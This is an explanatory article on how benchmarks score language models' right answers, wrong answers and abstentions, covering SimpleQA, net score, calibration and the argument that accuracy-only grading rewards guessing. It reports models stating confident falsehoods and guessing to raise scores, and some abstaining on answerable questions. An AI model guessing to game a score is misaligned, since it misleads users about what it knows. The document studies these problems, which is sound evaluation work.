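# Scoring Language Models for Factual Reliability and Abstention in Routine Evaluation

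## How tests score right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. When people ask these models questions, the models sometimes state a plausible falsehood as confidently as a fact, which is usually called a hallucination. A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer because it does not know. Most standard tests count only right answers, so hallucinations and abstentions both score zero. Researchers, AI developers and the organisations that publish model rankings disagree about whether routine testing should treat the two differently.

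Abstention is different from refusal. In its 2026 guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union) uses "refusal" only when a model declines because of safeguards, the technical measures that stop users from extracting harmful material. For example, a model refuses when it will not explain how to make a poison, but abstains when it cannot supply a stranger's birthday. Many writers use the two words loosely, but the dispute over scoring is about abstention.

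### Benchmarks, leaderboards and headline metrics

A benchmark is a set of test questions or other tasks together with a metric, which is a rule for turning a model's responses into a number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a community of researchers must adopt the tasks and metric as a shared way to compare methods. It traces the practice to the 1980s, when Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped build a common framework for scoring speech recognition and machine translation.

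*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the mathematics benchmark GSM8K as follows. The ability of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school mathematics word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning that an answer either agrees with the reference answer or does not. A simple program can make that comparison. Where answers vary in wording, testers often use a second language model to grade them, a method called LLM-as-a-judge.

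A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one benchmark, or on several combined. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs several dozen, including *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which ranks models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The company also combines nine evaluations into a single "Intelligence Index". A leaderboard may report half a dozen numbers for each model, but it ranks the models by only one, the headline metric, and company announcements tend to quote that number.

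The choice of headline metric affects how models are built. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, points out that developers in effect optimise such scores throughout development, when they select data, architectures and algorithms. If the headline metric rewards guessing, a technique that makes a model guess less will appear to make the model worse, and developers will have a reason to leave it out.

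### Fluency, accuracy and reliability

A high score can reflect different merits. One is fluency, meaning how natural, well formed and assured a text reads, whether or not it is true. For many years the standard automatic scores for generated text measured similarity to a reference text, a rough stand-in for fluency. BLEU (2002), a metric for machine translation, computes what share of the short word sequences in a machine's output also occur in a human translation. ROUGE (2004) similarly counts overlaps between a machine's summary and ideal summaries written by people.

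Suppose, as a made-up example, that the reference sentence is "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1937". The false answer "The bridge opened to traffic in May 1973" matches seven of the eight words and six of the seven adjacent pairs. The answer "I do not know when the bridge opened" matches only three words and two pairs, so the false answer scores much higher when a test counts overlap. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) explains that overlap counts weigh every portion of a text equally, although a few words carry most of the meaning, so a small change that makes a statement false can have little effect on the score.

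Preference votes are the other main way fluency affects a ranking. A voter sees two models' answers to the same prompt, usually without the models' names, and picks the better one. The Elo formula, also used in chess, then turns the wins and losses into a rating. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes interactions with humans in its definition of a benchmark, so a vote-based ranking counts as one. Artificial Analysis uses votes to rank models on their ability to build interactive 3D scenes, which seems sensible because the task has no reference answer. Questions of fact are harder for voters, because a voter who does not know the answer has little to judge by except style.

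There is some direct evidence that an answer's tone sways the people judging it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had models write answers under instructions to be more or less assertive, then compared the factual errors that crowdworkers marked with those that experts found. Crowdworkers reported more errors in the unassertive answers than in ordinary ones, while experts found fewer. Unassertive answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains part of the experts' lower count but not the crowdworkers' higher one. Preference votes therefore reflect both tone and correctness, where voters can see it. Testers who want to measure fluency alone have to tell judges to separate it from correctness, as *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) does by instructing a model judge that a "factually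 wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly".

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, with wrong answers and non-answers both counting as zero. It fixes the problem in the bridge example, since "1973" now earns nothing. It is also easy to compute, which helps explain why it is so widely used. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, 40.7% used only exact matching, and 13.0% used human ratings. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation creates pressure to favour whatever a machine can easily score. Under exact matching, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer because it doesn't match the reference, except on the rare question where "unknown" is the reference answer.

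Reliability here means how far a user can depend on what a model asserts. A reliable model makes few false statements relative to true ones, abstains when it doesn't know, and expresses confidence that matches how often its answers are right. It need not know much, and a model that answers every question can be unreliable even if it is right more often than its rivals. "Reliability" can also mean success on every one of several repeated attempts, which pass^k measures.

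Critics of routine evaluation make two complaints that people often confuse. The first is that ranking answers by votes can reward fluency, so that a false answer beats a true one because it reads better. The second is that accuracy-only grading, although it checks the facts, gives an honest "I don't know" the same zero as a fabrication. Fixing one problem leaves the other in place. Replacing votes with exact matching removes the false answer's advantage over the true one, but a model that is unsure still gains by guessing. The arithmetic of scoring mainly concerns the second complaint.

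### When a guess pays

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked for a person's birthday and doesn't know it. A guess of 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on a test that counts only right answers it earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses ends up with a higher score than one that abstains.

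Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response when right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. An abstention always scores 0. At least one possible answer must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0.

The classic remedy is to charge for errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite work on it as old as C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on recognition errors and rejections. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. If the model has probability p of being right, then

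expected score from answering = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if p − L(1 − p) is greater than 0. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and therefore

p > L / (1 + L) = t

To maximize its expected score, a model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold t and abstain when it is below. At exactly t, both choices have the same expected score.

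| Error penalty L | Confidence threshold t | Right answers needed to offset one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 |

The top row is ordinary accuracy. Its threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile, as in the birthday problem. Solving the formula for L gives L = t/(1 − t), which an examiner can use to find the penalty needed to discourage a given kind of guess. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1/365 chance of being right, so its break-even penalty is 1/364 of a point. For a blind guess among four options, it is a third of a point. A very small penalty is therefore enough to deter hopeless guesses. For guesses that are right 40% or 60% of the time, the examiner has to decide how bad an error is.

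An equivalent scheme gives 1 point for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. As before, a model does best to answer when its chance of being right exceeds t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scheme into the penalty version, so the two create the same incentives. Kalai and colleagues use the partial-credit version in their experiments because they find it easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

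The algebra doesn't determine L. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking doesn't give a value for L. The harm an error does also depends on the question. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a hallucination about how much weight a lift can carry. The rule also depends on the model having a usable estimate of p. A model that is 90% confident but right half the time will keep answering at L = 3 and lose an average of one point per question.

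### SimpleQA and its three grades

To apply a penalty, a grader has to tell an abstention from an error. OpenAI built its SimpleQA benchmark around that distinction, and much of the later argument uses its questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's 4,326 short factual questions, each meant to have a single, indisputable answer. For example, one question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the answer is Michio Sugeno.

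Human annotators wrote the questions. Each question had to specify the kind of answer required, for example by asking "which city" rather than "where". The answer could not change over time, and a web page had to support it. A second annotator then answered each question independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. A third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, chosen at random. Wei and colleagues estimate from the mismatches that about 3% of the questions are faulty, mostly because the question is ambiguous or reputable sources disagree.

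The questions also had to be hard. Each writer looked at responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore useful for comparing models on hard questions, but a 50% error rate on it does not mean that half of a model's everyday factual answers are false.

A language model is given the question, the reference answer and the response, and grades the response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is graded correct and "Virgil van Dijk" incorrect. A response that names Weghorst but tentatively adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect, because it contradicts the reference answer. Hedging is allowed if the response gives the right answer and doesn't contradict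 it. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, as does advice to look the answer up. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand and disagreed with the grader on two of them.

They then needed a single number, and discussed two. The F-score combines the share of all questions that the model got right with the share of attempted questions that it got right. If c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and a the number of abstentions, the formula is

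F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

Adam Kalai, later first author on the *Nature* paper, pointed out a loophole in the F-score: a model that is more than 50% sure always gains by answering, however serious an error might be. The threshold is usually lower than 50%, because a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers' cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions, kept the F-score as the headline metric and reported a best result of 55.6, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that level, any guess with better than about a 28% chance of being right raises the expected score.

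Wei and colleagues also proposed a fixed penalty for wrong answers, which has no such loophole but requires the tester to choose a somewhat arbitrary number. They noted that to score above zero with a penalty of 9, a model must be right on at least 90% of the questions it attempts, and none of the eight models they tested came near that. In practice, many people who quote SimpleQA have used neither score. Kalai and colleagues observe that accuracy is often its headline metric, contrary to what Wei and colleagues intended.

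### Measures of reliability

The same three counts yield several other measures. Write N for the total number of questions. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

This is the penalty rule with L = 1, so its confidence threshold is 50%. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) adopted this score as the headline metric for its benchmark of 6,000 questions, at first under the name Omniscience Index. Its grader has a fourth grade, partly correct, for an answer that is accurate but too coarse, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8. Partly correct answers count in N but neither add nor subtract points. Before each question, the models are also instructed to answer only if confident.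 SimpleQA's standard prompt does not include this instruction, so scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

The hallucination rate, as Jackson and colleagues define it, looks only at the questions that the model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = i / (N − c)

It is the share of those failures in which the model asserted something false instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer. Other writers, including OpenAI in its account of the subject, use the same phrase for wrong answers as a share of all questions, i/N. The two versions can differ a lot for a highly accurate model, because N − c is then small.

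Net score and hallucination rate can also rank two models in opposite order. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting first on net score, with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. By subtraction, it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it failed to get 21% right, its hallucination rate was a little over half. Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting had the lowest hallucination rate on the same board, at 4%. Fable 5.2 leads on net score because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it guesses wrong on the rest more often than it declines to answer.

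Another way to present the counts is as a pair, coverage against error rate:

coverage = (c + i) / N

error rate = i / (c + i)

Coverage is the share of questions that the model attempts, and the error rate is the share of those attempts that are wrong. (It equals 1 minus what Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted".) A model that becomes choosier moves down in coverage and, if it has any sense of what it knows, down in error rate as well. The pair leaves the trade-off open for the reader to settle. In the original SimpleQA results, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% of the questions and was wrong on about 56% of its attempts; GPT-4o attempted 99% and was wrong on about 61%. Which is preferable depends on L, and the penalty score follows from the pair once L is fixed:

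average score = coverage × (1 + L) × (share of attempts that are right − t)

The last factor determines the sign of the score, so a model scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than the threshold t.

All of these measures treat an answer as either given or withheld. Calibration deals with degrees of confidence, and is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions, reports a calibration error next to accuracy. Its testers ask the model for an answer together with a confidence between 0% and 100%. A well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions where it claims 50% confidence. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine-written proofs in theoretical computer science, follows the same method and writes out the formula. The tester sorts the N answers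 into bins by stated confidence. If bin k holds n_k answers, with average confidence conf_k and a share acc_k of them right, then

calibration error = √[ Σ (n_k / N) × (acc_k − conf_k)² ]

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 60% of those right. On the other 40, it gives 50% confidence and gets 50% right. The second group adds nothing to the calibration error because its confidence matches its accuracy. The first group has a gap of 0.3 and makes up 0.6 of the answers, so it adds 0.6 × 0.3², or 0.054. The calibration error is the square root of that, about 23%. Every model in the first round of results on *Humanity's Last Exam* had a high error of this kind, commonly because it gave wrong answers with high confidence.

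Wei and colleagues measured models' confidence in two ways. They asked the models to state it, and they asked the same question 100 times and counted how often the most frequent answer came back. Accuracy rose with confidence on both measures, so the models' confidence was some guide to whether their answers were right. Stated confidence was consistently higher than accuracy. Repetition gave a closer match for one model, o1-preview, whose most frequent answers were right about as often as they recurred.

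A related measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and states 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), five of fifteen models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of its answers right, but Claude Opus 4.6 was the best calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.103. A human tester who was right only 70.5% of the time scored 0.105, which placed third or better. Calibration is therefore different from knowledge. It is also different from freedom from hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time has a calibration error of zero.

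### Two models compared

A comparison in the Methods section of the *Nature* paper illustrates most of these measures. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The rubric was closed, meaning the prompt did not tell the models how errors and abstentions would be scored. The first three rows of the table are the published results, and the others follow from the formulas.

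| Measure | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right (accuracy) | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Coverage | 36.8% | 97.4% |
| Error rate on attempted questions | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| F-score | 23.4 | 20.9 |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Hallucination rate | 24.8% | 96.7% |

On accuracy, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by 4.6 percentage points, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It gave about 200 more right answers, but also about 2,400 more wrong ones. Every other score that ranks the two models puts GPT-5-mini ahead. A leaderboard sorted by accuracy would place o4-mini first without showing the extra wrong answers.

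How heavy must the error penalty be to reverse that order? The average scores per hundred questions are 16.0 − 20.8L for GPT-5-mini and 20.6 − 76.8L for o4-mini. They are equal when 56.0L = 4.6, which gives L ≈ 0.08. A tester who regards a wrong answer as even a tenth as bad as a right answer is good should therefore prefer GPT-5-mini. The figure is so low because of what o4-mini's extra attempts bought. It attempted 60.6 more questions in every hundred than GPT-5-mini did and got 4.6 more right, a return of 7.6%, and 7.6% is also the confidence threshold that corresponds to L = 0.08. For this pair, at least, the choice of a precise penalty hardly matters, because almost any penalty above zero gives the same order. (The ranking on accuracy is itself fragile, since it reversed when Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would count.)

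Both models score below zero at L = 1, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would beat them, since it would score 0 at any penalty. It would overtake o4-mini once L passed 0.27 and GPT-5-mini once L passed 0.77. A model breaks even at L = 1 when half of the answers it gives are right, and fewer than half of GPT-5-mini's were. In the first AA-Omniscience results, which Jackson and colleagues published in 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that never answered would have placed fourth. The model that abstained most still attempted 42% of the questions.

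## The case for penalising errors in the main benchmarks

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang make the best-developed argument for changing how the main benchmarks are scored, in a preprint released in September 2025 and a revised version published in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that models keep hallucinating partly because the tests that matter most to developers reward guessing. They think more hallucination tests would not fix this, so the main benchmarks must stop scoring abstentions as failures. The steps in their argument are not equally strong. Two are theorems, one is a survey of benchmarks, and one is mostly an assumption about how developers choose between models.

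### Why models are left guessing

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Falsehoods in that text are an obvious source of hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model should be expected to make errors even if the text contains no falsehoods.

They get there by way of an easier task. Imagine a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and invalid, and test it on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. Any language model can serve as one. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem then links the two tasks:

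error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements. δ is a kind of miscalibration: the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the probability threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. The ratio |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates.

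A pretrained model will therefore make errors wherever valid statements are hard to tell from invalid ones. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so pretrained models rarely misspell. Some errors arise because the model represents the problem badly. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, and OpenAI's preprint cites this as a failure of the same general type. Models process text in chunks called tokens, which makes letters hard to count. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that is missing from its training text.

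To estimate how many such facts there are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If many facts in the training data appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. Write sr for the share of training examples that are facts seen exactly once, and N for the number of examples. In a simplified setting where the facts are arbitrary and each has one right answer, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

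error rate ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Correction terms would lower that bound by 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but by only one point with a billion. Kalai and colleagues prove the bound by treating the right answer for a fact absent from the training data as if it were drawn at random after training, so the model cannot depend on it. They also describe an algorithm that comes very close to the bound, which leaves little room to improve the bound. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version that left out prompts and the option of abstaining.

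The bound applies to pretrained models with a small δ, and finished products need not have a small δ. A model that says "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, which the bound allows because the model's δ is large, at least if the training text usually gives answers. OpenAI lists "hallucinations are inevitable" among the misconceptions that the work should correct, and adds that abstaining does not require a very capable model. A small model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas one that knows a little has to judge how far to trust its own answer. The rest of the argument uses the theorem only to show that after pretraining there will be many questions on which a model's best answer is a guess, and that later training has to teach it what to do with them.

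### From grading to model selection

Kalai and colleagues accept that many of the existing methods for teaching a model to abstain are effective. They argue that hallucinations persist anyway because of how models are graded, and they prove that abstaining is never the best response when only right answers earn points.

OpenAI's preprint compares two hypothetical models. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same, except that it guesses wherever A would abstain. B scores higher on tests that grade answers only as right or wrong, so a developer who chooses by score will choose B.

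Several hallucination benchmarks exist, but the 2025 AI Index, Stanford's annual survey of the field, found that they "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". OpenAI argues that even a good one would do little to counter the hundreds of benchmarks that reward guessing.

Suppose a new technique makes a model abstain on one question in ten, where its guesses used to be right 30% of the time. Its accuracy falls by 3 points on every ordinary benchmark. On a benchmark that gives 0.75 of a point for abstaining, its score rises by 4.5 points, because 0.75 replaces an average of 0.3. A developer who averages nine ordinary benchmarks with one of these sees the average fall by about 2 points. If four of the ten benchmarks gave this credit for abstaining, the average would stay the same, and with five it would rise.

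However, the result depends on the tests' weights, not their number. If the single reliability benchmark made up half of the average, the technique would raise the average. A sufficiently prominent side test could therefore solve the problem, but Kalai and colleagues do not pursue this remedy.

### Ten influential benchmarks

To see how common right-or-wrong grading is in the main benchmarks, Kalai and colleagues looked at four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Two, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks, three of which appear in both. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, rank models on their own tests. The four leaderboards cover ten distinct benchmarks.

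| Benchmark | Task | Grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | Right option | None |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Right option | None |
| Omni-MATH | Hard mathematics problems | Comparison with a reference answer | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Accuracy | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Right option or exact match | None |
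| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | Accuracy | None |
| IFEval | Writing that must obey set instructions | Whether the text obeys them | None in practice |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems from GitHub | Accuracy | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | Accuracy | None |
| WildBench | Requests from real chatbot users | Model judge, 10-point scale | Minimal |

WildBench is the only one of the ten benchmarks that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, but it may give more to a hallucination. Under its rubric, a response scores 3 or 4 if it does not help the user solve the problem in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 if it is fair but has some issues, such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" rarely solves the user's problem, so a judge who follows the wording could give it a 3 and give a partly invented answer a 6. Kalai and colleagues infer this from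 the rubric and do not report how judges have scored abstentions.

The full HELM collection contains hundreds of tests, and some of them reward abstention. In BBQ, a test of social bias, one question describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. But BBQ is on HELM's safety leaderboard, not its flagship one, which fits the complaint that such tests exist but are not among the main benchmarks.

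The survey is small and dated. Kalai and colleagues chose the leaderboards for their prominence, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped being updated in 2025. The lack of credit for "I don't know" also matters more for some of the ten benchmarks than for others. There is little reason to reward that answer when the task is to write a summary without commas. The criticism applies most strongly to tests of knowledge and reasoning, which make up most of the list.

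Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, found the same pattern in four other benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K. None of them gives credit for declining to answer, while a blind guess earns an average of a quarter of a point per question on the two that use multiple choice. Ravikumar says these four dominate leaderboards, though that was truer a few years ago, since they all date from 2021 or earlier. Still, the two lists together suggest that benchmarks have been scored this way for several generations.

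### Stating the penalty in the question

If benchmarks penalise errors, someone has to set the size of the penalty, and that choice can change the ranking. Ravikumar re-scored the original SimpleQA results for eight models. GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth at an error penalty of 1, just below Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview came first both on accuracy and at a penalty of 1, but dropped to fifth at a penalty of 2, where the two models that abstained most took the top places. Ravikumar therefore wants leaderboards to publish scores across the whole range of confidence thresholds, so that readers can look up the ranking that matches how serious errors are for their own use.

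If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be. A model that is well suited to a penalty of 3 points will lose points by abstaining too often on a test where the penalty is 1. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule, for example that an abstention earns 75% credit. The rule can also be that only right answers count, in which case the model is told to make its best guess. A model that does well under all these instructions is both knowledgeable and able to control when it guesses. Existing benchmarks could adopt this method without new questions.

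In February 2026 they tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all of SimpleQA. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination, not which model was best. The technique they chose was a simple consistency check. The model answers each question twice, independently, then sees both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, the first answer stands. Otherwise, the model abstains.

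They ran every model with and without the check. In the closed-rubric condition, the models received only the question. In the open-rubric condition, the models also received a sentence stating the credit for abstaining, which was 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. These credits correspond to error penalties (L) of 0, 1, 3 and 9. When the credit was 0, they instructed the models never to abstain, so the check instead had the model pick the better of its two answers.

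The table gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed, L = 0 (accuracy) | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
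| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers all four models' accuracy under the ordinary closed rubric, with Gemini 3 Pro dropping from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer going by accuracy alone would discard the technique, even though it removes most of the hallucinations in three of the four models. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers, which falls from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44% to 14% for GPT-5, from 47% to 15% for Grok 4 and from 30% to 20% for Claude Opus 4.5. Under the open rubric, the check raises every model's score at every penalty, including 3 and 9.

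Without the check, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. The prompt stated the stakes, and the models abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough.

The open rubric accounts for less of this than the paper's emphasis suggests. In the closed column for L = 1, where the models were not told of any penalty, the check already improves every score, so a plain error penalty is enough to make the technique attractive. The open rubric makes a difference at L = 0, where the check no longer lowers accuracy, but there the check is a different procedure (choosing between two answers) and gains only one or two points. It also takes three calls to the model where the baseline takes one, and the scores are not adjusted for this.

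Stating the scoring rules can also raise models' scores, so even evaluators who care only about accuracy have a reason to do it. In the results without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 that only right answers counted raised its accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46. An ordinary accuracy table had therefore understated what Claude could get right by nine percentage points, because Claude was abstaining on questions where a guess would often have been right.

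### Whether models respond to stated stakes

Open rubrics assume that a model can take a stated penalty and act on it. Other experiments have found much weaker responses.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models they would lose points for a wrong answer, and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only when a model is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost every question on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and GSM8K, and their abstention rates barely changed as the penalty rose. Also telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

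The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to their reliability. Wang and colleagues applied the threshold rule to it to decide whether each model should answer. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, with scores divided by 1 + L to make them comparable across penalties. So the model could often report that it was unsure, but it did not use that information when deciding whether to answer.

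It is unclear why these models were so much less responsive than those in the SimpleQA experiment. Many were smaller and cheaper, and the questions required reasoning more than recall. Wang and colleagues also described a penalty for errors, whereas Kalai and colleagues described a credit for abstaining. The wording is probably not the whole explanation, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results with penalties in a small side experiment.

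A third experiment falls in between. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions that leans towards obscure facts. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer and 0.4 for "I don't know", and took away 1 for a wrong answer. It also asked for a confidence level and included five short principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. With only the payoffs removed, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. With the payoffs, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong.

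A model that abstained at random could achieve that by luck, so Zong and colleagues also asked for a best guess after every abstention. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini had withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right, so its abstentions were reasonably well targeted.

However, the size of the payoffs had little effect on how often GPT-5 mini answered. With a penalty of 1 for errors and a credit of 0.2 for abstaining, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 60%. A credit of 0.8 raises that threshold to 90%. GPT-5 mini answered 59% of the questions at the lower credit and 61% at the higher one, where 38% of its answers were wrong. It scored about 0.46 points per question at the higher credit, but would have scored 0.8 by never answering. On SimpleQA Verified, the full prompt cut the share of questions it answered from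 100% to 74%, but the error rate among its answers fell only from 87.3% to 87.1%. Zong and colleagues ran the model at its minimal reasoning setting, which may have hurt its performance.

The three experiments suggest that mentioning a payoff often makes a model more cautious, but the size of the payoff matters much less. This makes it harder to control a current model by changing the number in the prompt. It is less of a problem for a benchmark, because a model that does not adjust to the stakes will rightly score badly when they are high, which gives the developer something to fix.

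Some researchers are already trying to train models to respond to stated stakes. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained on prompts with a one-sentence cue that states a reward for abstaining of between 0.2 and 0.8. The model always abstains with the same formatted phrase, so a tester can detect abstentions by exact match, without a second model as judge. Wang and colleagues found little sensitivity to stated stakes, so it seems right to treat it as an ability that models have to be trained to have.

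### From a better score to a better model

The SimpleQA experiment shows that a score with an error penalty would favour a useful technique. Developers still might not adopt the technique, because they also care about cost, speed and what customers like. Settling the question would take an experiment in which similar teams build models for different scoreboards, and nobody has run one. The claim that accuracy rankings perpetuate hallucination rests on the plausible assumption that developers build models that rank well. There is at least one exception, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it had lower closed-rubric accuracy on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

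Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all made their models better at abstaining through post-training, the stage after pretraining, without any reform of the benchmarks. Ravikumar regards this as the strongest objection to his own position. He replies that post-training works where a model can detect its own uncertainty, and conjectures that it fails where the model is confident but wrong. His main evidence comes from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, on which extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. That figure is based on two pairs of models. It suggests that one kind of training harms abstention, but it does not show that new scoring is necessary.

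Ravikumar would no longer consider benchmark reform a prerequisite, only a complement, if post-training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a benchmark of questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Until then, he wants four changes: separate scores for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions; published abstention rates; test sections in which abstaining is the correct response; and calibration figures alongside accuracy. He would start by printing the new scores next to the old ones and promote them only if they change the rankings in ways that matter. He also warns that a model may abstain more often in some languages than in others, which an overall score would hide.

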